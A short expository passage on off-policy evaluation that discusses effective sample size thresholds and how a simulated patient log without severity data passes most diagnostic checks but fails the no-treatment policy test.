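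A passing mark for effective sample size is hard to set. Rhee asks for at least 10% of the log, but the number of patients matters more than the percentage. Ten per cent of the 500 sepsis patients would be 50. Even if all 50 survived, mortality could still be as high as 6%, by the rough calculation used for failure-free runs. Ten per cent of the stroke registry would be nearly 4,500 patients, enough to measure quite a small risk if the weights were right.

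The invented log without severity fails only one of these checks, the evaluation of the no-treatment policy. Its weights average 1, its effective sample size is 300, and it gives the correct survival rate for the doctors. Importance sampling and regression agree that 95% of patients would survive without the drug. This is a possible figure, and the log records no prognosis to subtract. The no-treatment evaluation reveals the problem because doctors already know that withholding the drug from severe cases is dangerous.
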